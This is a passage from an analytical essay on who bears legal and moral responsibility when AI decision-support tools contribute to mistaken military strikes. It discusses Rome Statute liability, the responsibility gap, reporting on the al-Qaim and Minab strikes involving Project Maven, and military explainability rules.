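National law can also punish less serious fault. US military law, for example, makes it an offence to neglect one's duties, so a court martial could convict an officer without proof of a war crime.

An opaque score mainly affects the evidence. The colonel can cite the 0.93 as a reason for believing the vehicle was a launcher, and a prosecutor cannot show that the detector's reasoning was obviously bad. But the prosecutor does not need an explanation of the score to prove recklessness. A record showing that the colonel had read about the earlier mistakes would be more useful than an explanation.

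### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. It must also show that the commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, or to refer them for investigation.

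Under Article 28, the general in the farm example is criminally responsible only if the general's forces committed a crime. If the colonel made an honest mistake that is not a crime, the general is not criminally responsible for it under this article, even if the two warnings are enough to prove that the general "should have known". The detector cannot be the subordinate who committed the crime, because software cannot commit one.

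If the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt and finds that the colonel was reckless, the general's inaction becomes important. The general did not need to understand neural networks to suspend the detector, restrict it to other kinds of terrain or order a second photograph for every target. Two reports of destroyed farm vehicles were enough to justify any of these steps.

If nobody had established what the earlier strikes hit, the general would have received no warnings. A court would then have to ask whether the general should have arranged better checks.

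### State responsibility

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I (1977), a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands". A claimant does not have to prove that any one officer had criminal intent. The Rome Statute provides that its rules on individual criminal responsibility do not affect state responsibility, so a state can still be responsible if an officer is acquitted.

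This makes state responsibility well suited to what Blanchard and Bruun call the "many hands problem", in which many people's decisions, from design to use, shape a system's behaviour. In the farm example, the official left out a warning, the general ignored two reports and the colonel skipped a check. All three worked for the same state, so the victims would not need to work out how much each contributed.

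The victims would still need to show that the state broke a rule. If the colonel had taken the second photograph and it had also seemed to show a launcher, the attack might have been lawful and the state would owe no compensation under Article 91. In *War Torts* (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful. Victims would then not have to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model.

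It is also hard to find a court that can hear the case. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and the farmer's relatives cannot bring a case there themselves. They may find a national court that will hear them, but the state can classify the test report and the log of the colonel's decision. The state may therefore be legally responsible for the strike without ever having to account for it to a body that can question it.

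### Developers and procurement officials

Companies are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, and the International Criminal Court can try only natural persons. An employee of the contractor could in principle be tried for assisting a war crime, but Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers aiding only if the person acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who wanted the detector to work would rarely have had that purpose.

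National law may be broader. Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it an offence to aid or abet a grave breach of the Conventions. Sari and Evans warn that people at companies supplying AI to British forces could be criminally liable for aiding a disproportionate attack. This liability would still require that a grave breach took place. In the farm example, the contractor also disclosed the detector's weakness, so its staff would be much harder to blame than if they had hidden it.

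Victims may find it equally hard to sue the company. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, relatives of those killed sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court held that US law barred such claims over combat operations.

The procurement official did much to cause the strike but does not fit easily under any of these rules. The duty to verify targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not naturally cover someone who bought software a year earlier. The colonel can also argue that it was reasonable to rely on the manual, since Sari and Evans accept that commanders need not test systems personally and may rely on experts where appropriate. The more reasonable that reliance was, the weaker the case against the colonel, but the official's negligence is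 still not a war crime. The ministry could discipline or dismiss the official, but only if it kept the contractor's warning and a record of who removed it.

Sari and Evans see a wider problem in how armed forces now acquire AI. Companies often build a product with private money and then offer it to the military. The law mostly regulates how armed forces use the product, so a company can lawfully develop a tool that no army could lawfully use. In Britain's main military AI guidance, the section covering ethics and law has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Sari and Evans want the Ministry of Defence to tell companies what the law requires before they finish their designs.

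### Does legal review cover decision support?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A lawyer making this determination would have had the most obvious opportunity to ask about the missing farm vehicles. But a detector that draws boxes on a screen is not a weapon, and states have not agreed on whether it is a means or method of warfare.

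Sari and Evans would count a system as a method of warfare if other units attacked the targets it nominated without anyone making a further decision, but not if it only informed a commander's decision. The ICRC's interpretation is broader and includes decision support that influences how armed forces use weapons.

Under Sari and Evans's test, the answer may depend on how carefully people check the output. If they approve every target within seconds, the human decision may be only a formality, and a lawyer reviewing the software before purchase cannot know whether they will do so. The ICRC's interpretation avoids this difficulty, but it could cover much ordinary software, since maps and weather forecasts also influence how armed forces use weapons.

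A state can avoid the dispute by reviewing targeting software voluntarily. The reviewer would still need evidence, and 20 lorries would not show how often the detector mistakes a tractor for a launcher. A sensible review could limit the detector to tested terrain, require a second source for each target, and require new tests whenever developers retrain the model.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias makes an argument that has roughly these steps:

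1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to know how it will behave.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it acquired from data, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict its behaviour.
3. They therefore lack sufficient control over some of what it does.
4. It would be unfair to hold them responsible for the resulting harm, and traditional ideas of responsibility offer nobody else.

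Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon wrongly kills civilians, the candidates are the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations and could not control its choices.
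4. The officer is not responsible if the weapon chose a target that the officer's orders did not determine.
5. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. Nobody is therefore responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

Decision support changes Sparrow's fourth step, because an officer approves the target. A Pentagon official told CNN in a statement that responsibility for lawful use rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* also quotes Gary Corn, a former senior military lawyer, who said investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output.

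That reply is convincing in the case of the colonel, who had time and a drone available. It is less convincing for a junior reviewer who has 20 seconds per target and no access to the evidence. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Blaming the reviewer could protect the people who set the pace and chose the software.

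Another reply is that using an untested tool can itself be culpable. People who cannot predict a machine's next output can still decide whether and where to use it and what other evidence to require. Matthias also exaggerates, in his second step, how unpredictable a fixed detector is. If engineers have thousands of new images, they can run the detector on them and estimate how often it will fail, though they cannot test it on every image it will receive in a war.

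Institutions can also assign responsibility in advance. A ministry could name one official who certifies the detector for each type of terrain and another who must suspend it after two confirmed mistakes. Sparrow's supporters could object that naming an official does not give that person control, so punishment would still be unfair. This objection is strong if the official has no access to the test data and no power to refuse, but much weaker if the official had both when accepting the job, especially if the penalty is dismissal rather than prison.

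These replies do not remove every gap in responsibility. If the detector had passed thorough tests on farm vehicles and the colonel had checked a second photograph, but both were still wrong because of an extraordinary coincidence, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The same is true when a properly inspected shell has a hidden defect and lands on a house, and few people conclude that using shells is always unethical.

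### What weak testing makes foreseeable

Scarce data can be a reason to excuse people or to blame them. The ICRC warns that machine learning can fail in ways that are "impossible to anticipate in testing", which supports the colonel's claim that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. But Sari and Evans say it is readily foreseeable that AI systems will make errors outside the conditions they were built for. Both can be right. Nobody could have predicted that this tanker would score 0.93, but anyone who had read the test report could have predicted that the detector might often be wrong about farm vehicles.

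The ministry's test left it with little knowledge of the detector's false-positive rate. The detector raised no false alarms on 20 lorries, but the 95 percent upper confidence bound on that rate is still about 14 percent. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in the district, five of them launchers, and the detector finds all five. At a false-positive rate of 14 percent, it would also flag about 140 of the other 995 vehicles.

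| True false-positive rate | Wrong flags among the other 995 vehicles | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1 | 83% |
| 1% | 10 | 33% |
| 14% | 139 | 3.5% |

The test cannot rule out any of these possibilities, even for vehicles like the 20 lorries, none of which was a farm vehicle. An official who understood this should have foreseen that most flags might be wrong. The colonel could not have made the calculation without the test report, but could have asked how the detector had performed on farmland.

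Legal rules may differ in how they treat a person who avoids learning about a system's flaws. If a crime requires knowledge, an official who orders no further tests knows less, which makes the crime harder to prove. The duty to verify targets gives a commander less protection, because it covers information the commander could reasonably have obtained. A legal system that relied only on intent and knowledge would therefore give people a reason not to test.

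More testing can also reduce blame for a mistake. If the detector had produced no false alarms in 3,000 independent trials on similar farm vehicles, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 0.1 percent, and relying on it would be more reasonable. The strike would still have killed the tanker's driver, but it would look more like an accident than negligence.

If a launcher may be about to fire on a city and an army has only a weakly tested tool, using the tool could be justified because doing nothing might kill more people. The weak testing is still a reason to use any remaining time, such as the colonel's nine minutes, for other checks.

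A headquarters can also foresee mistakes across a whole campaign. If it approves 1,000 strikes and each has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, it should expect about ten wrong strikes and can be almost certain of at least one. This gives it a reason to investigate strikes and to lower the error rate before the next one. It does not show that the headquarters intends to attack civilians, since any army in a long war can expect some mistakes.

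### Blame, public answerability and prevention

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is four problems with different causes. People may be unable to find anyone who deserves blame. Those involved may be unable to explain their actions to others, and public officials may be unable to answer to a public forum. People may also fail to recognise or act on their duty to prevent harm.

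A government can answer to the public for a strike even when no one is to blame. If the farm strike had been an accident, a minister could still tell parliament which model the army used, how the contractor had tested it, who approved the target and what the colonel checked. The minister could not explain why the model gave the tanker a score of 0.93, but that gap would be much smaller than if the ministry had kept no records or refused to release them.

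The duty to prevent harm began before the strike. Once the official knew that the test had included no farm vehicles, they should have passed on the warning, restricted the detector or asked for more tests. This duty did not depend on whether anyone later died. The contractor's engineers might also have had a moral duty to ask whether their warning had reached the operators, although no rule of targeting law required them to.

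Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that no single technical or legal measure can solve all of these problems. A better explanation of the score might help the minister answer parliament, but the manual would still have lacked the warning. Naming an official to take the blame would help only if that official also had the time, data and authority to stop the army from using the detector on farms.

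## What do documented strikes show about tracing AI's part in a decision?

In the farm example, everyone knew that a detector had flagged the vehicle. The public cannot be sure whether one flagged the targets of two real American strikes, in Iraq in 2024 and Iran in 2026. Named officials have confirmed some of the facts about these strikes, anonymous officials have supplied others, and some are openly disputed.

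### The al-Qaim strike

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked militias in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The main public source is *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026), which came from a joint investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm.

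| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| US forces struck more than 85 targets that night | Official: Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East |
| Project Maven's algorithms helped identify the targets | Official: Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer |
| The strikes killed one civilian | Official: a Pentagon review released in 2025 |
| The civilian was al-Rawi | Airwars' identification; the Pentagon had sent his family a letter of condolence |
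| The strikes killed up to five militia medics and damaged a field hospital | Unconfirmed reports |
| AI helped select the target of the strike that killed al-Rawi | Disputed |

A Central Command spokesperson first told the journalists that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

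The second answer makes the first much less informative, because an investigation will find no indication of AI if nobody used it or if nobody looked for it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says the assessments have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. The Pentagon had already counted the death among the casualties of that night's strikes, but the command seems to lack a record linking each strike to the software that contributed to it.

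Moore told Bloomberg that computer vision had been used "to identify where there might be threats", which also leaves its part in this strike unclear. A detector could have found the car, confirmed a target that an informant had named, or played no part here and found a rocket launcher somewhere else. Even if it found the car, it may not have made a mistake. Nobody has published who or what was in the car. If the car was the right target, the error was in overlooking a man nearby or accepting the risk to him.

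Airwars also says that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq. Scarce training data could therefore have mattered, but no public evidence connects that figure to this strike.

The condolence letter, signed by the Air Force chief of staff, did not describe the strike or say who would answer for it. Al-Rawi's brother says the family received no payment from the US military.

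In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, said the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If staff copied that disclosure into the file for each strike, a spokesperson could answer the journalists' question in minutes. The disclosure would be of little use if it were lost when someone summarised the product for the next stage.

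### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Two Bloomberg reports published by the Los Angeles Times give much of the detail on how the school became a target: *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026). The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* draws on video, satellite images and interviews in Iran and elsewhere.

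Sources disagree on how many people died. The best-supported minimum is 157, the number of dead Airwars identified by name, including 123 children, although its researchers had to work from outside Iran. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to the Associated Press, but Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes to them a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, and Klare more than 170. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 in June and more than 150 in September.

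| Date | Event | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than ten years before the strike | Iran fences off part of the base and turns it into a school | Associated Press, from satellite images and open maps |
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Bloomberg, from commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Bloomberg, from commercial satellite images |
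| 2019 | An analyst notes changes at the site in a tool that has no link to the target database | Unnamed officials |
| 2019 to 2026 | Others review the building several times, but nobody updates the database | Unnamed officials |
| February 2026 | Staff load the site into Maven, still classified as a Guard facility, and it emerges as a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | US missiles hit the school | Unnamed officials; President Trump has disputed it |

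Reports differ on what the analyst wrote in 2019. Bloomberg's sources say the analyst remarked on changes to the site, while a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A targeting officer who read the word "school" should have removed the building from the list immediately, but a reader told only about new walls would have had to work out what they meant.

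It is also unclear which image the targeting staff used. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing The New York Times, says the image was seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from about 2019 should have shown the football pitch that was visible in 2018. The staff may have had a poorer image or missed what it showed.

The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it and that its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit office criticised the system in 2020. For the 2019 note to reach a commander, someone would have had to notice it in one system and type the change into another.

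The military also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that everyone there knew this list was out of date. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the centre's staff, which ended its work updating the list.

### What Bloomberg's sources said about Maven

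Bloomberg's September report relies on unnamed officials who were directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They described an accumulation of small failures. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to finalise each one. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but much of that work now took several minutes in Maven.

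The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If the account is accurate, staff treated the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked the record. This mistake differs from the automation bias measured in the aircraft experiments, where people followed wrong advice.

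The officials also blamed staffing. Hegseth had reduced the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. These teams helped planners confirm that targets were military and advised on smaller weapons (Michigan Public, 2026). They did not review the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. At 15 minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or about three working days for ten people and 31 for one.

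Such a review was not mandatory, and Bloomberg's sources did not know whether it would have raised doubts about the site. A reviewer who looked at a recent image would have had a reasonable chance of raising them, since mapping the civilian surroundings was part of the job. A reviewer who checked only the target database would have found the same wrong classification as everyone else.

Cohen reports a more serious allegation from unnamed sources, who said senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". Both accounts could be true, because the staff who expected Maven to raise an alarm may not have been the commanders who ignored one. But the two accounts call for different remedies, because an automatic alert would help staff who did not know the data was old but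 would not stop commanders from dismissing it to save time.

Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing shows its software caused the error. It also said it was not responsible for the accuracy of the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says. Palantir's denial is therefore compatible with the officials' account, in which people relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for.

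After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests an automatic check was feasible, but it might not have caught the error in Minab, because the function can only compare the records it has access to.

### The reporting that blames people

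Three weeks after the strike, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that analysts had made the mistake. Its sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades and that military lawyers examined. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

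These sources also thought AI could have prevented the strike. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers would normally check each target and send anything odd to software that compares old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they requested this comparison at Minab. Even an internet search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

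In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the commentator dolos suggests, as an assumption, that the error may have begun when the military gave the whole base a single target entry while the building was still part of it. The military then copied that entry into a contingency plan that sat unused for years, on this account. This is plausible, but only the history of the database entry could confirm it.

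Some former insiders put more weight on the failure to verify intelligence. Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", because a targeter's work only starts with imagery and first intelligence reports. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for not checking its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely fill targeting jobs in 2017. The Decoder adds that target vetting, a formal step that tests the intelligence behind a target, is optional. It is unclear whether Central Command used it.

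The case against blaming AI is strongest on how the building got onto the list, and the later news of the 2019 note supports it there. The case is weaker on the days before the strike, because Albergotti's sources mainly described what reviewers normally do, while Bloomberg's described what investigators said had happened. People could have made the original error, and reliance on Maven could then have helped it go unnoticed.

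No public evidence shows that AI chose the school in Minab by itself (The New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*). But witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

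### The US response and the UN finding

By 11 March, a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces were responsible and had probably used outdated data. The New York Times (2026) first reported the findings, and a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed them through two more unnamed sources. The White House replied that the investigation was still going on.

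Trump's statements have changed several times. He first blamed Iran without evidence, then said he did not know enough and would accept the inquiry's results, according to Reuters (2026). In June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike, but suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated". Officials have repeatedly said that the United States does not target civilians. The government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

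In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court needs for a conviction. The Pentagon declined to comment.

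The mission's finding on verification does not depend on whether AI was involved, since the duty to check a target applies either way.

### The unreleased Pentagon report

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full investigation in March and assigned it to an Air Force general from outside his command. The general submitted the findings in April, and they have stayed with Central Command since. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained its actions less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

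CNN's sources also said the military had not finished the three-stage assessment it usually does after a notable strike. It completed the first two stages within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the outside general's investigation replaced that stage and the two could not run together, but one of CNN's sources said they could have. Central Command also gave only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, so people planning new strikes in Iran could not learn from them.

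In October, sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried the story and the Pentagon's reply that it had no updates. The causes were still unpublished on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic.

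Congress has tried to use the annual defence bill to obtain the report. In June, senators added a provision that would limit Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over the investigation (Stassis, *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, 2026; ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to submit the final report within 30 days of completing it. In mid-October, negotiators were still working on a common text.

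The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing, so the 30 days in the House wording may never begin. The Senate's travel limit avoids this problem because it applies until the Pentagon delivers the report.

The elections may matter more than either provision. Democrats have signalled they will investigate the handling of the war when they take over both houses of Congress next year, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Faces Questions Over Kuwait Strike That Killed Six US Troops*. Articles of impeachment read in the House in November accuse Hegseth of failing to protect civilians, HeadTopics' *Hegseth holds first Pentagon briefing since May as House impeachment vote nears* reports. Hegseth called the impeachment effort "the politics of personal destruction".

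### Opacity, scarce data or an old record?

The public evidence does not show that an opaque model or scarce training data caused the Minab strike. As in the earlier example of an informant's report that was six years old, a decision tree would have used the same outdated listing. An accurate explanation of a neural network's ranking might have cited only that listing. With either model, the reviewer would also have needed the listing's date, its source and the analyst's note from 2019.

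The Minab strike therefore supports the case for traceability much more than the case for interpretable models. The missing information was the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and who last confirmed it. Training data could have mattered if staff had run the image-comparison software and it had missed the playground, but nobody has reported that they ran it.

Burrell's second source of opacity, a lack of technical knowledge, does appear in the officials' account. Staff who expected Maven to catch stale intelligence did not understand what the system checked. A clear sentence in the training material might have corrected this.

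Model opacity could still have played a part. Nobody outside the government has seen why Maven recommended striking the site on the first day, or whether it ranked the school above other targets. If a ranking that nobody could explain put the school among the first targets, people may have had less time to find the error.

An investigator of the al-Qaim strike has to know whether a detector flagged the car before asking why it did. Even an interpretable detector would leave that uncertain if nobody recorded its use.

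### Records that would settle AI's role

Most of the useful records are ordinary logs and files.

| Strike | Record | Question it could answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| al-Qaim | List of the night's targets, with coordinates and times | Was the car among the targets Moore described? |
| al-Qaim | Maven's detections at that location, with images, scores and model version | Did a detector flag the car, and when? |
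| al-Qaim | The file proposing the target | Did the first lead come from software, an informant or an intercepted call? |
| al-Qaim | The internal investigation | Did anyone check for AI before reporting "no indication" of it? |
| Minab | Full history of the database entry, and the 2019 note | Who classified the site, who reviewed it, and did the note mention a school? |
| Minab | Maven's inputs, rankings and screen displays for the site | Did the software change its priority, and could users see the age of the data? |
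| Minab | Warnings about old intelligence, with the names of those who dismissed them | Did commanders knowingly accept stale data? |
| Minab | Review and approval logs | Who checked the site, for how long, and against which images? |
| Minab | Palantir's contract and the training given to users | Did anyone tell staff that Maven would detect stale records? |

In both cases, AI's part in the decision depends on when the software produced its output. If a detector flagged the car only after an analyst had chosen it, the software may have confirmed the choice without causing it. If Maven recommended the school after planners had already assigned it to the first day, the recommendation may have had no effect on the decision.

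Interviews can help explain why an officer trusted a result, but they are a poor substitute for Maven's logs because some of the officers misunderstood what Maven did. Investigators would also need a stored copy of any language model involved to run it again. The Pentagon has since replaced the models that Maven used in February.

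## Should armed forces require explainable AI, and what do their rules demand?

No treaty requires military AI to be explainable. NATO, the US Defense Department and Britain's defence ministry have adopted rules or principles under which people should understand the systems they use, but the wording is loose enough that a black-box model could satisfy most of it.

Some of these texts call for explainability, which means that a person can get understandable reasons for an output. Others call for traceability, which means keeping enough records to reconstruct a decision, or for auditability, which means that someone other than the developers can inspect the records, training data and design documents. A system can be auditable without being explainable. For example, an auditor could have every parameter and training image of the small launcher detector and still not know why it gave a lorry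 a high score.

### What the rules require

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Its Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. NATO adopted AI principles in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. Britain's defence ministry issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, the same year. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy dates from 2023. States endorsed a Blueprint for Action at the 2024 Seoul summit of REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI.

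| Text | Key wording or content | What it requires | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US ethical principles (2020) | "transparent and auditable methodologies"; staff need an "appropriate understanding" of the technology | Auditability and general understanding | Department policy |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Explainability and auditability | Binds the department, for weapon systems |
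| US AI strategy (January 2026) | An "AI-first" force, with priority on speed | Neither | Department policy |
| NATO principles (2021) | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Explainability and traceability | Political commitment |
| NATO revised strategy (2024) | Recommits to the 2021 principles | No new explainability goals | Political commitment |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Systems and outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Explainability, in general terms | Binds the ministry's staff |
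| Political Declaration (2023) | Data sources, design procedures and documentation must be transparent and auditable | Auditability | Not binding |
| REAIM Blueprint (2024) | Personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" outputs | Explainability and traceability | Not binding |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 (2024) | International law applies to military AI | Neither | Not binding, though the law it affirms is |
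| UN conventional weapons conference (November 2026) | Two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons | Nothing yet | Undecided |

Directive 3000.09 has the clearest wording on explainability and is binding within the US military. But it covers weapon systems, so a program that ranks names in an intelligence database may fall outside it. The directive also leaves room for judgement, because it requires designers to use explainable technology only to an "appropriate" degree.

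Almost all of these texts use words like "appropriate" and "relevant". Suppose a ministry gives its officers a manual listing the vehicles a detector can recognise and the conditions in which developers tested it. The manual gives them a general understanding of the detector, which may be enough to comply, but it doesn't explain any single output. An officer who reads that the test included no farm vehicles could question a flag on a farm, but would not learn why the detector gave a particular water tanker a score of 0.93.

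Sullivan notes in his Lieber Institute article that NATO named "Explainability and Traceability" as a core principle in its first AI strategy but set no goals for explainability in the revised strategy. The Political Declaration does not mention explainability, and its transparency provisions concern what goes into a model rather than the model itself. Sullivan suspects that ChatGPT and similar products encouraged governments to develop AI first and deal with explanations later.

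Even the binding rules apply only to the organisation that wrote them. The UK Ministry of Defence can discipline an official who ignores JSP 936, but it can rewrite the document without another state's agreement, and the family of someone killed in a strike would find it very hard to enforce it in court.

### What changed in 2026

US policy has moved towards developing military AI faster. Hegseth argued in January that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the effects of "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In June, President Trump replaced his predecessor's memorandum on AI and national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists four pillars of the new policy. The "assurance" pillar requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.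 The "accountability" pillar bars agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. An opaque model could meet all of these conditions, and agencies could meet even the accountability conditions without being able to tell a court or Congress why a system had recommended a target.

The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, which envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But if a future system started actions itself, the person monitoring it would have less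 time to ask for reasons than an officer who has to approve each strike.

The most prominent international talks concerned autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November, a review conference of the convention gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, since 163 states had called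 for negotiations the month before.

Even a binding instrument might not cover decision support, because the weapons under discussion attack without anyone having to approve the target, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States discuss the wider military use of AI in a separate UN process. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for informal UN talks in June, points out that AI is already entering decisions about whom to target and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February, fewer than half of the countries attending endorsed new non-binding principles, and neither the United States nor China did.

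### Arguments for a requirement

Explanations let other people judge a decision. Sullivan compares targeting with policing, where an officer has to state the evidence and reasoning behind an arrest. He argues that the legality of a military action often depends on the explanation a state or commander gives for it.

The law of armed conflict also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during operations. Sullivan thinks this requires commanders to know why someone or something is a target, what military advantage the attack offers, and how much civilian harm to expect. If software merged all of this into one recommendation, a commander who learned that a family had moved into a targeted building could not tell whether they had already been counted in the recommendation.

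Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argue in *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021) that using a fully opaque AI system could violate the law of armed conflict, although they accept that the law does not regulate opaque AI directly. Their reason is that opacity makes it hard to foresee what a system will do and to explain what it did. They urge states to build interpretability into systems during development and to weigh it against performance.

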